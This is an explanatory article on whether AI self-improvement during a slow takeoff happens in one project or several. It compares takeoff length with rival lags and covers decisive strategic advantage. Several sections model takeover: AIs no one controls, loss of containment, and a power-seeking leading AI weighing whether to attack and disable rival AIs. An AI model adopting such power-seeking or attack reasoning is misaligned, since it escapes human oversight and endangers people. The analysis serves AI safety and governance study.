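# Will self-improving AI emerge in one place or in several during a slow takeoff?

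## What it means for AI self-improvement to happen in one place or several

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI, which then contributes more to the next round. People may do most of the work at first and continue to do some of it for a long time. The process can run in a single project or in several at about the same time, where a project is a company or state programme that develops frontier AI under a single leadership. Rivals would have time to start their own process if the first lasted ten years, but not if it lasted a weekend.

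The answer matters for containment, which means keeping an AI system, its copies and its effects within limits that people set. A dozen laboratories in several countries, some of which may refuse inspections, would be harder to guard than one. The answer also matters for dominance. If one project has far more capable AI than everyone else, whoever directs that project (or the AI itself, if nobody directs it any longer) may be able to impose its will on the rest of the world. If five projects have roughly equal systems, the other four may be able to stop any one of them from doing so.

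### From Good's machine to the laboratory

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, supposed that people would one day build a machine good enough to design a better one, and expected an "explosion" to follow. He made a fuller argument in 1965, which Ord (2026) takes as a starting point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought people would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes.

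Good's argument requires the design work to repeat, a step he left implicit and Ord makes explicit. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better than the last at AI research in particular. The argument leaves open how long each round takes, how large each gain is, and how many such machines exist when the process starts. Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine", and much of the later writing also refers to a single machine, but no premise requires there to be only one.

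In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers Good's starting condition sufficient but far stricter than necessary, because natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight and no grasp of computer science. An AI well short of Good's machine could still speed up the research that leads to its successor.

That is roughly the present situation, and Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement is broad enough to include it. His definition covers every stage from people doing almost all the research to AI doing all of it. A system may edit its own files or help build an entirely new system. The gains may explode, multiply the speed of progress by some amount, or soon fizzle out. His early examples include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks, in 2016, and AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices,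 in 2022. By 2026, his examples also included AI that helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them.

In this form, a whole laboratory improves itself, with its people, models and computers working together. Researchers choose a direction, and the current model writes code, proposes variants and reads the results. Data centres run the experiments and then the long training run that produces a new model. The new model takes over the old one's share of the work and perhaps some of the people's share too. This completes one turn of the feedback loop, and Ord calls the time it takes the generation time. A laboratory can't complete the loop if it has a brilliant model but no chips to train a successor, or plenty of chips but nothing new to try on them.

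The more of an AI laboratory's input comes from its own output, the more its self-improvement speeds up. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with Google. If Google makes web search 10% faster and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's services fed its employees, drove their cars and organised their thoughts, and all of these improved by 10%, the next round might go nearly 10% faster. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. A search company is far from that point because search is a small part of what its staff do, whereas an AI laboratory's product can do the laboratory's main work.

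Self-improvement inside one project is a matter of degree, because a laboratory buys its chips from someone else, hires people trained at universities, and reads other people's papers. It is also hard to see from outside. In their RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They think the laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders would do far worse if they had to infer it from indirect signs.

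### One system, one project or one country

"One place" can mean a single AI that runs on one set of machines and revises itself. It can mean one project, which keeps the gains it makes. Or it can mean one country, where one government's laws apply.

Suppose a company in California runs 50,000 copies of its best model as researchers in data centres in Texas, Norway and Japan. No single system is improving itself, and the machines are in three countries, but every gain goes into the company's next model, so the process is local to one project. If a rival across the street does the same with its own model, there are two independent self-improvement loops, even though both head offices are in one city and under one government. If engineers change jobs between the companies and take ideas with them, advances pass from one project to the other, with or without the first company's consent. This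 is called diffusion, and it makes the loops less independent than they look. If the government merged the two companies into a national programme, there would again be one project, even with all the computers in the same places.

"Local" self-improvement normally means that the gains stay within one project. Distributed self-improvement happens in several projects, or across a network of them. The other two senses matter for other purposes. Anyone who wants to switch an AI off needs to know how many copies are running and on which machines, and a state that wants to seize or inspect the hardware needs it to be on its own territory. To guard against extreme concentration of power, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.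 The first measure would do less than it seems to without the second, because one company could own every data centre in all of those countries.

After debating the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 over whether one AI could outrun the rest of the world, Yudkowsky sketched two extremes. In his "extremely local" case, there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their AIs differ too much to exchange improvements. The first AI to cross the threshold does so through an idea that nobody else has, and it stays a single unified system as it grows. In his "extremely global" case, many projects run similar AIs that trade improvements freely, and the pressure to improve any one of them comes mostly from the whole economy of AIs. Very large systems split into parts with their own goals. Each sketch ties the number of systems to the number of projects, but Yudkowsky warns that the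 features of each case might not occur together. The California company, for example, keeps every discovery to itself, but its AI still consists of 50,000 copies that somebody has to coordinate.

### Two meanings of a slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so a forecaster can expect it to begin decades from now and finish within hours.

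Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from matching an ordinary human adult to vastly exceeding the combined intelligence of humanity. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These divisions reflect what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. Over months, they could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones, and over hours, everything would depend on earlier preparation. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely, but he did not rule out a slow one.

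The meaning of "slow takeoff" has since changed. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. The lag matters most for rival projects. It is the time between one project reaching a level of capability and the next reaching it, and years are long enough for a competitor to raise money, fill a data centre and train a model. A slow takeoff in this sense lasts years or longer, so it includes the upper part of Bostrom's moderate range.

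In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the debate, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth far faster than today's. Christiano also described a fast takeoff as a breakthrough in a small group and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across many groups. Under that description, a slow takeoff happens in several places by definition.

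Bostrom defines a "slow" takeoff by its duration, while Christiano defines it by whether a smaller boom comes before the larger one, so a takeoff can be slow by one definition but not the other. Suppose AI spreads through offices and factories, and world output doubles between 2030 and 2034. Then, in 2035, AI goes from human-level research ability to far beyond it in five months. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's, and near the fast end of moderate. A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition but not by Christiano's. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes AI that improves over a long period while it remains too small a part of the economy to move total output. When it does become large enough, output jumps with little warning in the statistics.

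The forum post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to people using "slow" to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because AI contributes to AI research throughout instead of only near the end. One commenter gives a related example in which the first AI that transforms the economy needs a training run of 3 × 10³³ operations and superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Progress between the two can be perfectly smooth even though they arrive only a year apart. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of a gradual takeoff was nearly as fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that in the model, AI went from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

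Smooth progress can feel like a jump to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and which people can measure only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

Years of visible build-up may come before a rapid final stage. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, describes gradual progress until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then a sharp rise once it crosses some threshold. The page quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who expects any fast takeoff to begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". A long build-up could attract many projects, but it would not determine how many of them were about equally advanced when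 the final stage began.

### Speed, sudden leads and dominance

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom, is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world if it chose to. What counts as enough depends on the era. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage also requires more than the power to destroy, so a state that could ruin every other state but would be ruined in return does not have it.

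An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several hold comparable power. An actor may be a company, a government or an AI system that no one controls. A multipolar outcome could still leave ordinary people with little say. Yudkowsky observes that AIs could trade improvements with each other, while humans would be left out because they cannot download new algorithms into their brains.

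People who agree about the shape of a takeoff can disagree about dominance. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sets out five views, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Drexler, whose scenario consists of many specialised AI services instead of one general agent. In the table, "intelligence explosion" means a runaway form of the feedback loop.

| Whose scenario | Large changes to the world beforehand | Intelligence explosion | One project suddenly far ahead of all others | One project able to dominate |
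|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not |

Christiano and Kokotajlo differ only in the table's last column. Both expect AI to change the world well in advance, both expect a runaway loop, and neither expects one project to leap ahead overnight. They disagree about whether a project can still get massively ahead, by outspending its rivals or by turning a small lead into a large one. The table does not include calendar time. The wiki's author mentions it as another possible axis but doubts that the real disagreement is about timing.

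The table is one person's undated reading, and the author is unsure of several cells. Kokotajlo has more than one scenario in mind. Hanson's "probably not" is shaky, because a note beneath the table quotes him as accepting that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's, though he disputes that one AI system would outgrow everything else. The five opinions show that informed people combine speed, suddenness and dominance in different ways, but they cannot prove that the three are independent. The author has doubts about one combination, dominance without a sudden lead in AI, because a project that already dominated could probably gain such a lead soon afterwards.

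Containment is separate from all of these. It covers the AI's trained parameters, the machines that run them, every copy, and whatever the copies do in the world. A project could hold a decisive strategic advantage over every rival and still have lost control of its own AI. Several evenly matched projects might each keep control of their AI, or one of them might fail to. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies.

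## Takeoff length compared with the gap between projects

Suppose one project reaches the point where its AI does most of the research on its own successor, and then needs time W to pull decisively ahead of everyone else. If a second project reaches the same point within W, two self-improvement loops run at once. Otherwise, the leader has won before the second project starts. If W is two weeks, a rival six weeks behind starts too late, but if W is two years, the same rival has more than 22 months to improve its own AI before the leader can pull decisively ahead.

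The comparison depends heavily on when self-improvement is counted as starting. Several developers already use AI in AI research, so by Ord's broad definition several self-improvement loops are running now. The comparison becomes informative only at a higher threshold, such as Bostrom's crossover. Even the crossover has no exact date, because AI may overtake its human researchers on one kind of task after another.

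### Bostrom's argument and his technology races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares three lengths of takeoff with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before another begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be overwhelmingly ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

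These judgements rest on an estimate of how long lags usually are. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both treated as strategically important:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | United Kingdom, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | United Kingdom, 1957 |
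| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | United Kingdom, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | United Kingdom, 1979 |

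Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The lags in the six races average about 26 months, but three are four months or less and the other three are at least three years.

Some of the figures depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in 1953, but the 36-month gap is measured to its 1955 test, its first in which fusion supplied most of the power. Alan Shepard reached space a month after Yuri Gagarin but did not orbit the Earth. John Glenn became the first American to do that ten months after Gagarin. An AI laboratory might likewise match a rival's test scores long before it matched the rival's ability to speed up research.

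The follower in all six races was also a superpower that knew it was in a race, spent heavily and often had spies. The third competitor to succeed usually took much longer, and in human spaceflight it took 42 years. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI because they need no new physical infrastructure. Academics discovered two central methods of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had secretly known them since the early 1970s. The lag was again a few years, even though the academics did not know that anyone was ahead of them.

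One project can finish far ahead of another even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the crossover, and Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable it and take permanent control. He compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first goes over the top.

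The example fits the comparison of lag with W if W is measured from the crossover. W is then three months and the lag is still six, so the leader finishes before its rival reaches the crossover. The example looks like an exception if W is measured over the whole takeoff, which lasts twelve months.

### The chance that a rival starts in time

Nobody knows the lag in advance, so the comparison has to use probabilities. The simplest assumption is that rivals start at random, at a constant average rate λ for all of them combined. The chance that none starts within W is then e^(−λW), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−λW). If three rivals would each take a year on average to start, λ is 3 a year and the average wait for the first is four months. If W is six months, λW is 1.5, so the chance that at least one rival starts in time is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%.

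| Average gap before the first rival | W = one week | W = six months | W = three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (λ = 12 a year) | 21% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Four months (λ = 3 a year) | 6% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| Four years (λ = 0.25 a year) | 0.5% | 12% | 53% |

The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has observed the rate at which projects start loops of this kind, and gaps in test scores between today's models measure something related but different. The formula is still useful for showing when the length of W matters. With an average gap of four months, the chance rises from 25% at a W of five weeks to 95% at a W of one year. If W is longer than a year, its exact length matters little, but the difference between one month and six matters a lot.

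Current forecasts of takeoff fall near the top of that range or above it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months. It compares this with forecasts from the AI Futures Model for the same stretch, whose medians range from 9 to 18 months and whose 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If W equaled the median takeoff length and the average gap were four months, the chance of a rival would be 89% for a 9-month takeoff and 99% for an 18-month one. But W may be shorter than takeoff, if a leader becomes unstoppable halfway through, or longer, if the leader still needs a year after takeoff to build factories and weapons.

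The length of takeoff also depends partly on what laboratories choose to do. In the same paper's model, laboratories that coordinate put a much smaller share of their effort into research than they would while racing, which stretches the 18-month takeoff to 69 months. That would give outsiders far longer to start their own projects.

Bostrom's six races give a small test of the assumption that rivals arrive at random. With an average lag of 26 months, the formula gives a 21% chance that the follower arrives within six months. Three of the six did. Six cases can't settle much, but the split between very short and very long lags suggests that followers don't arrive at a single constant rate.

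### What the formula leaves out

Rival laboratories read the same papers, buy from the same chip makers and hire each other's staff, so their progress is correlated. Multiple discovery in science offers a parallel. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that someone else would have made most breakthroughs if their discoverers had never lived, and he modelled repeat discoveries as independent random events. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested his account on 12,564 influential papers published between 1900 and 2020. They treated papers as versions of one breakthrough if later authors stopped citing the same earlier work and cited those papers instead. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems at about the same time.

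If the discoveries were independent, the number of versions per breakthrough would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very high numbers are extremely rare. Li and colleagues found a long tail instead, and found it again in three other collections of repeated discoveries. They take this as support for Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable, but not for his mathematics. Their test does not measure how many months apart the versions appeared. The long tail could mean that one discovery prompts the next, or that some problems are more ready to be solved than others.

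Either explanation weakens the case for using a single λ. Suppose self-improvement is equally likely to depend on a method that other laboratories soon find (λ = 5.5 a year) or on one that is very hard to find (λ = 0.5 a year). The average rate is still 3 a year, but the chance of a rival within six months falls from 78% to 58%, and within three years from over 99.9% to 89%. If a project is still alone after three years, it almost certainly depends on the hard-to-find method.

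Rivals can also start sooner when the same thing is holding every project back. If five laboratories need a new generation of chips and receive them in the same quarter, a rival may start within weeks of the leader. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world must therefore be improving at a similar pace in that period, which makes it harder for one project to reach the crossover alone.

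Extra competitors may shorten the gap less than the formula implies. Under random arrivals, doubling the number of equal rivals halves the average wait. Bostrom notes that if completion times instead follow a bell curve, the expected gap between first and second shrinks very slowly as projects are added. With a standard deviation of 12 months, that gap averages about 13.5 months for two projects, about 8 months for five, and still more than 6 months for ten. He also doubts that there would be many serious contenders, since a single technological goal usually attracts no more than a handful.

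The leader may be able to block newcomers by buying up the supply of chips, persuading its government to shut competitors down, or sabotaging them. If the leader needs six months to pull decisively ahead but can stop anyone else from starting after the first month, the chance of a rival falls from 78% to 22%. But a state that fears being dominated might attack the leader's data centres, which would lengthen W.

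The lag may change once the leader's loop is running. A RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which capability, deployment and reinvestment feed each other and the gap between leaders and followers widens. Copying would narrow the gap. A rival eight months behind at the start could take twelve months to begin its own loop, or only four, so we can't predict the lag from today's gap.

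W is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on how strong everyone else is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. He reasons that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more doubtful that an advantage in AI would lead to dominance so easily. It discusses the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, a project with brilliant designs would still have to manufacture the weapons, and the number it needed would depend on its rivals' existing arsenals.

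The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for 49 months but did not gain control of the Soviet Union. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader suggested that a ruthless government could have used those years to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The argument can't be settled, but the two readers disagree about how much damage the Soviet Union could absorb, which can't be determined from facts about the American bomb alone.

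Surprise also matters. In the same discussion, Christiano considers a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% because AI research turns out to be worth far more than anyone thought. He thinks a slow change wouldn't matter much, since others would have time to notice and invest. He considers a sudden change unlikely, and even less likely if people communicate clearly about what is coming.

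A rival that starts in time can also lengthen W by competing for chips and customers or by preparing to defend itself, which makes it more likely that another rival will join. With λ = 3 a year, the chance that at least two rivals start rises from 44% within six months to 80% within a year.

### The time needed to attack and to defend

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein replace W with something more specific in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. They ask how likely it is that one superintelligence emerges rather than several, once at least one AI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. The competitors in their model are AIs pursuing their own goals, so a project matters only as the source of such an AI. The leading AI tries to disable its rival permanently, and the rival tries to put up a defence first.

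They use "takeoff" in a narrower sense than Bostrom does. It begins when an AI comes into existence and ends when the AI acts autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Let takeoff last T for both AIs, and let the second AI start after a lag L. An attack takes time A to prepare and a defence takes D. The leader can attack at time T + A, and the follower's defence is ready at L + T + D. The leader wins if T + A < L + T + D. T cancels, so the condition is A < L + D.

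The follower can therefore lose even if defence is much quicker than attack. If an attack takes 40 days, a defence takes 20 and the lag is 30, the leader strikes 40 days after its takeoff ends, 10 days before the follower's defence is ready. Defence may not be quicker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on research in computer security, where small investments tend to favour the attacker. If each side has the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both find the same one. Larger investments may shift the balance, because a defender that finds nearly every flaw leaves the attacker little to exploit.

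More surprisingly, the length of takeoff makes no difference in this model. A rival 30 days behind is no safer after a takeoff of ten years than after one of ten days. Two AIs could develop side by side for a decade, and the first to become capable of an attack could still eliminate the other. Bostrom may be right that a slow takeoff probably includes several projects, but only one might survive.

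T cancels only because the model assumes that both AIs take equally long to take off and that nothing that happens during takeoff counts as defence. Both assumptions are hard to believe if takeoff lasts years. Weaker AI systems could spend those years repairing software, and governments could prepare to shut down an AI that attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the model could give each AI its own takeoff, attack and defence times, though this would mean guessing more numbers.

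To get probabilities, they consider the six possible orders of A, D and L by length. The leader wins in the four orders where A is not the longest. In one example, someone expects the lag to be months, while attack and defence take days and defence takes about half as long as attack. This person gives those four orders a total probability of 92%. The leader's chance of winning is at least that high, because the leader also wins in some cases where A is the longest. For example, the leader wins if the attack takes 40 days, the lag is 30 days and defence takes 20, because the lag and defence add up to 50 days.

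Their other method gives each duration a bell curve. If the average lag is, say, 60 days, the average attack takes 6 and the average defence takes 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If the averages are instead 15, 30 and 3 days, the follower's defence is ready 12 days before the attack on average. With standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, that difference has a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the leader's chance of winning is only about 0.3%. Neither example should be taken as a forecast, because the inputs are invented and changing them moves the leader's chance from near certainty to near zero.

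Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about the two cyclists. He thinks the leader gains if takeoff starts slowly and then accelerates. In their model, the shape of the curve makes no difference, because only A, D and L determine whether an attack succeeds. The two approaches agree in Bostrom's example, since a six-month lead is enough whenever an attack takes less than six months. They differ if a steep final climb makes the leader so much more capable that it can prepare an attack in a week instead of a year, because the shape would then matter through its effect on A. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that capability can affect the three times, and that shape would matter if the odds of victory depended on relative strength.

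An AI that can win may still decide not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone. A leader that values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0 should attack only if it thinks its chance of victory is above 60%. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than coexistence would, any chance of victory is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

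An attack is less attractive when there are more AIs, because the leader has to divide its resources and beat every opponent before that opponent's defence is ready. If it had a 92% chance against each of four rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all four would be 72%. Uncertainty about who is ahead also favours defence. An AI that knows the gap is six months, but thinks it has only an even chance of being ahead, has to consider that a rival may already be attacking.

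The model leaves out bargaining, which may bias it towards a single winner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the omission by arguing that the AIs would have reasons to lie about their strength, and that the leader could accept a concession and attack anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might make bargaining work despite these problems, and several AIs would then be more likely to survive.

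### Calendar time and economic doublings

A six-month lead matters much more when technology changes fast than when it changes slowly. One way to account for this is to measure the lead in economic doublings, by dividing it by the time world output takes to double. At today's doubling time of about 25 years, a one-year lead is 0.04 of a doubling. If output doubled every year, the same lead would be one doubling. If it doubled every month, the lead would be twelve doublings, in which output would grow by a factor of about 4,000.

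A project's lead can shrink in calendar time while growing in doublings. Suppose the doubling time falls from ten years to one while the follower's lag falls from twelve months to three. The follower has then closed three quarters of the calendar gap, but the leader's advantage has grown from 0.1 doublings to 0.25.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could dominate even after a gradual takeoff. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes such a takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. An advantage that once took 30 years to build up would take three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times. But Kokotajlo concedes in the review that faster progress also shrinks projects' leads, so dominance may be harder to achieve than these shorter times suggest.

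How much a lead in time shrinks depends on what causes the acceleration. The review uses two cars to distinguish a lead in time from a lead in ideas. Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, one kilometre apart, so the second is a minute behind. If both double their speed at the same moment, they stay a kilometre apart but the time gap falls to 30 seconds. If each doubles its speed on passing the same signpost, the time gap stays at one minute and the distance grows to two kilometres. A faster chip that every laboratory can buy resembles the first case, while AI that speeds up only the laboratory that built it resembles the second.

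Measuring in months is enough to work out whether a second project starts before the leader pulls ahead, because the lag and W are both lengths of time. Doublings are more useful for estimating W, since they roughly indicate how much better the leader's technology will be. Neither unit suits everyone involved, since a parliament that takes a year to pass a law will probably still take about a year when output is doubling every month. A three-month lead could therefore have enormous effects and still be too short for any government to respond.

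World output may also be a poor measure of progress in AI. Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two will move together, while those who expect a rapid one think they could diverge. If AI research advanced quickly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy hardly changed, a six-month lead would be only 0.02 of an economic doubling but might cover several generations of AI. Doublings in research ability would then be the better unit, but they are much harder to measure than output.

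## Whether the leader's advantage grows as AI improves itself

Suppose two projects follow the same growth path, with the second four months behind. The lag stays at four months as long as no advances leak to the follower and each project has the same resources when it reaches the same stage. But the leader's advantage in capability depends on how much AI improves in four months, so it grows if progress speeds up and shrinks if progress slows down.

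### What a four-month lead is worth

Ord starts from the equation dA/dt = kA^r. A now stands for the capability of a project's AI, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall speed and depends on things like the number of chips. The exponent r measures how strongly progress speeds up as the AI improves. When A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast, which is twice as fast if r = 1 and four times as fast if r = 2.

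Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(r−1). This falls as A rises if r is below 1, stays constant if r = 1, and rises if r is above 1. The ratio between the two projects' capabilities does the same:

| Leader's capability divided by follower's | At the start | After 6 months | After 11 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5, k = 1 a year | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
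| r = 1, capability doubles every 6 months | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| r = 2, k = 1 a year | 1.33 | 1.67 | 5 | (singularity after 1 year) |

The leader's capability starts at 1 in each row. In the middle row, four months is two thirds of a doubling time, so the leader's capability is 2^(2/3), or 1.59, times the follower's. In the last row, the leader's capability after t years is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year, at the model's singularity. The follower reaches its own singularity four months later. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 plus the lag divided by the time left before the leader's singularity. With six months left, the ratio is 1 + 4/6, or 1.67. With one month left, it is 1 + 4/1, or 5, with the leader at 12 and the follower at 2.4.

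Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation would stop matching reality before then, but a model can still be useful until it does. In the example, however, the leader gains most of its advantage in the last few weeks, when the equation is least reliable.

The size of the lead also depends on the scale used to measure performance, though the lag in months does not. Ord points out that chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A four-month lead in chess would therefore be a constant number of Elo points and a constant multiple of the odds.

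### Where the exponent comes from

Better AI adds to the research effort, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Ord models this with a standard formula from the economics of innovation, written here with different letters: dA/dt = d × N^p × A^(1−q), where N is the number of researchers and d is the productivity of each. The exponent p is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress. The exponent q is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

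Suppose AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently it uses chips. The number of AI researchers is then C × A, where C is the amount of compute. Putting this into the formula gives dA/dt = d × C^p × A^(1+p−q), which is the original equation with r = 1 + p − q. If p is larger than q, r is above 1 and the lead widens, because the growing AI workforce speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

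*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, uses AIs that write research papers to illustrate when progress speeds up or slows down. Each AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs instead of one. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after requires 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if the number of papers required doubles each time.

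To estimate the balance for real software, they ask how many times its efficiency or usefulness doubles each time the total research on it doubles. They call this number r, but r is already the exponent in the growth equation, so the number is called s here. In the notation above, s = p/q, and software progress accelerates on fixed hardware if s is above 1.

The research group Epoch AI estimated s at 1.4 for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. Eth and Davidson raise the range to about 1–4 because these figures leave out improvements made after training and new capabilities. They then lower it to about 0.5–2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their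 experiments, which an explosion driven by software alone would lack. They give a 30–60% chance that AI progress would accelerate on fixed hardware once AI had automated AI research, if nobody acted to slow it.

Both adjustments are judgement calls of roughly a factor of two, and the number of people publishing papers is a crude measure of research effort. The final range also includes 1, so the estimate leaves open whether a lead would grow or shrink.

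Newer data don't narrow the range for s much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that s equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided growth is steady. Most of the estimates collected in the paper put efficiency growth between 3-fold and 10-fold a year, though one puts it at only 2.5-fold for the pretraining of frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Staff at frontier laboratories has grown 2- to 3-fold a year, and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency grows 3-fold and effort 3.3-fold, s is about 0.9. If efficiency grows 10-fold and effort 2.5-fold, s is about 2.5.

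If nobody duplicates work (p = 1), then r = 2 − 1/s, so Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5–2 for s corresponds to an r between 0 and 1.5. The example with r = 2 lies outside this range because it requires that ideas never get harder to find. With r = 1.5 and k still at 1, the leader is about 2.5 times ahead when its capability reaches 12, compared with 5 times when r = 2.

A lead can be large for a while even if returns are too weak for an explosion. Eth and Davidson give an example with s = 0.7, where the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If a follower automates its research four months after the leader and then goes through the same doublings, the leader is about seven times ahead just after the follower starts, and about 2.4 times ahead 300 days after the leader automated. This shrinking lead could still be much bigger than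 the ratio of 1.59 that a four-month head start would give at roughly today's pace.

### How strong the loop is now

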